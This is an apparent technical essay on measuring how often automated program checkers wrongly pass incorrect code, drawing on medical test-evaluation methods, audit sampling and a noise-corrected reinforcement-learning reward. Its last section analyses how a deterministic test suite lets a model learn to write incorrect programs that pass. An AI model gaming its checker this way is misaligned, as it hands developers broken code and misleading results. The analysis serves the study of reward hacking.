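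Using three oracles removes the need for a second group. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that one group then gives seven independent counts for seven unknowns. But all three oracles must err independently, which is unlikely for programs, because a subtle fault is hard for any test suite to expose. The two-group version has a further problem if strong contestants make subtler mistakes than beginners, because φ then differs between the groups.

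Even if the assumptions hold, rare errors are hard to measure this way. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* simulated trials of a cattle tuberculosis test with a specificity of 99.9%. With 50,000 animals in two groups, the estimate was precise only to about 0.4 percentage points either way, four times the false positive rate of 0.1%.

### Which programs to re-examine

A better oracle, such as a careful reviewer, may be too slow to check every program but fast enough to check some of them. The simplest way to choose these is at random. If the reviewer examines 200 of the 1,000 programs in the opening example, about 10 will be correct. The suite passes seven or eight of the 190 incorrect ones, which gives an estimate of 4%. This matches the actual rate, but judging from the sample alone, the rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 8%.

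Rechecking only the programs that pass is the counterpart of discrepant analysis. It can only lower the measured rate, whichever way the labels are wrong. Suppose the set has 100 programs, and the suite uses the same strict checker as the labelling oracle, so most of the mislabelled programs fail.

| | Pass | Fail | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programs in the set | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After rechecking the passes | 9 | 90 | 9.1% |
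| Truly incorrect programs | 9 | 60 | 13.0% |

The recheck removes one correct program from the passes and leaves 30 among the failures, so it moves the rate away from the truth. A better design examines every pass and a random sample of the failures. If a is the number of passing programs that are truly incorrect, F the number of failures, and g the share of sampled failures that are correct, then

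φ_W = a / (a + F(1 − g)).

If 10 of 30 sampled failures turn out to be correct, this gives 9/(9 + 60), or 13.0%.

When a reviewer rechecks only the programs that passed, the reviewer's mistakes also lower the estimated rate. Suppose 1,000 programs are all incorrect, a suite passes 200 of them, and the reviewer judges those 200 by tossing a coin. The reviewer will label about 100 of them correct. That leaves 100 passes among the 900 programs still labelled incorrect, so the rate falls from 20% to 11%.

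Medical researchers still use discrepant analysis, in which they follow up only the results on which a new test and the reference disagree. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* followed up 62 such results. The test's agreement with positive reference results then rose to 95.3%, although 34 of the disagreements remained unresolved. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* took a safer approach, reporting such retests separately and leaving the main results unchanged.

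Examining the known-incorrect set, however thoroughly, can't reveal selection, so the reviewer also has to look at programs labelled correct. In the example with 4,000 such programs, the suite passes 3,910, of which 120 are incorrect. A random sample of 400 passing programs would contain about 12 incorrect ones. If the reviewer also examines the 90 that fail, the estimate of φ is about 13%, but six more or six fewer incorrect programs in the sample would move that estimate to 17% or 9%.

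Zhang and colleagues made a similar check on the tasks that their SWE-Gym audit had cleared. They applied the full procedure to a random sample of 79 and found one confirmed flaw and one contested flaw. With a sample this small, as many as 9% of the cleared tasks could still be flawed.

### Storing a counterexample with each program

Experimenters can reduce later re-examination by storing a counterexample with every program in the set. The record should contain the input, the validator's verdict on it, the program's output, and why that output is wrong. Small inputs are best because people can check them by hand. For example, the program that starts its best sum at one billion prints "0 0" for the list 600,000,000 and 700,000,000. That list has only one pair, so people can see that the output is wrong without a reference solution.

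If every record is correct, ε is zero and the measured rate equals φ_W. Anyone who doubts a label can rerun the program. If someone later finds a fault in a reference solution, they can recheck the stored inputs and remove only the programs whose outputs were right.

The bound for selection still applies, with u as the share of incorrect programs that have no stored counterexample, either because nobody found one or because the failure was too rare to reproduce. Without some idea of how large u is, an experimenter can't put a useful upper limit on φ.

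The inputs should also stay out of the suite under evaluation, or the suite will reject the programs automatically. Zhang and colleagues turned their counterexamples into tests for training, and kept a test only if they had confirmed that every patch that failed it was wrong. The new tests reject 264 of the 484 confirmed wrong patches (55%), but only 25% of the wrong patches in a sample of passing patches from training.

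### The false-positive rate in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. The usual reward is 1 if the answer passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose to correct this reward for the check's errors. In the notation used here, their formula is

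corrected reward = (observed reward − φ) / (τ − φ).

A correct answer earns an observed reward of τ on average and an incorrect one φ, so the corrected averages are 1 and 0.

If the φ in the formula is too high, each pass adds more and each failure subtracts more. The table uses the true rates from one of the paper's experiments, φ = 10% and τ = 80%.

| φ used in the formula | Reward for a pass | Reward for a failure | Average for correct answers | Average for incorrect answers |
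|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 10% (true) | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1 | −0.17 |
| 70% | 3 | −7 | 1 | −6 |

The training program subtracts the average reward of the model's other attempts at the same task from each attempt's reward, so only the gap between the rewards for a pass and a failure matters. That gap is 1/(τ − φ). When τ is 80%, doubling φ from 10% to 20% makes the gap a sixth larger and increases the effect of chance errors in the verdicts by the same proportion. As φ approaches τ, the gap grows without limit.

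Wrong labels alone can give a flawless grader a measured φ of 38.5%. Its true φ is zero and its τ is 100%, so its rewards need no correction. Correcting them with the measured rate would widen the gap by 63%.

Cai and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with deliberately wrong values for the error rates. The results held up when the values were too low and got worse when they were too high. GRPO, a common training method, normally divides the rewards for each task by their spread. Cai and colleagues leave this step out because it cancels the correction, whether or not φ is right.

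The paper's second version of the correction doesn't need φ, only the share of correct answers that the check rejects. A small language model rechecks a random sample of the rejected answers to estimate this share. The estimate counts every accepted answer as correct, so it can't reveal false positives.

Both versions assume that the check errs at random, with the same φ for every incorrect answer. But a deterministic suite that passes an incorrect program once will pass it every time. With the true rates in the table, such a program earns 1.29 on every attempt, more than the 1 it would earn without the correction. The average for incorrect answers is still zero, but the model learns to write incorrect programs that pass. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real errors depend on the answer, and they tested the correction with error rates that varied by format. However, only the rate of rejecting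 correct answers varied, and every incorrect answer had the same 20% chance of passing.
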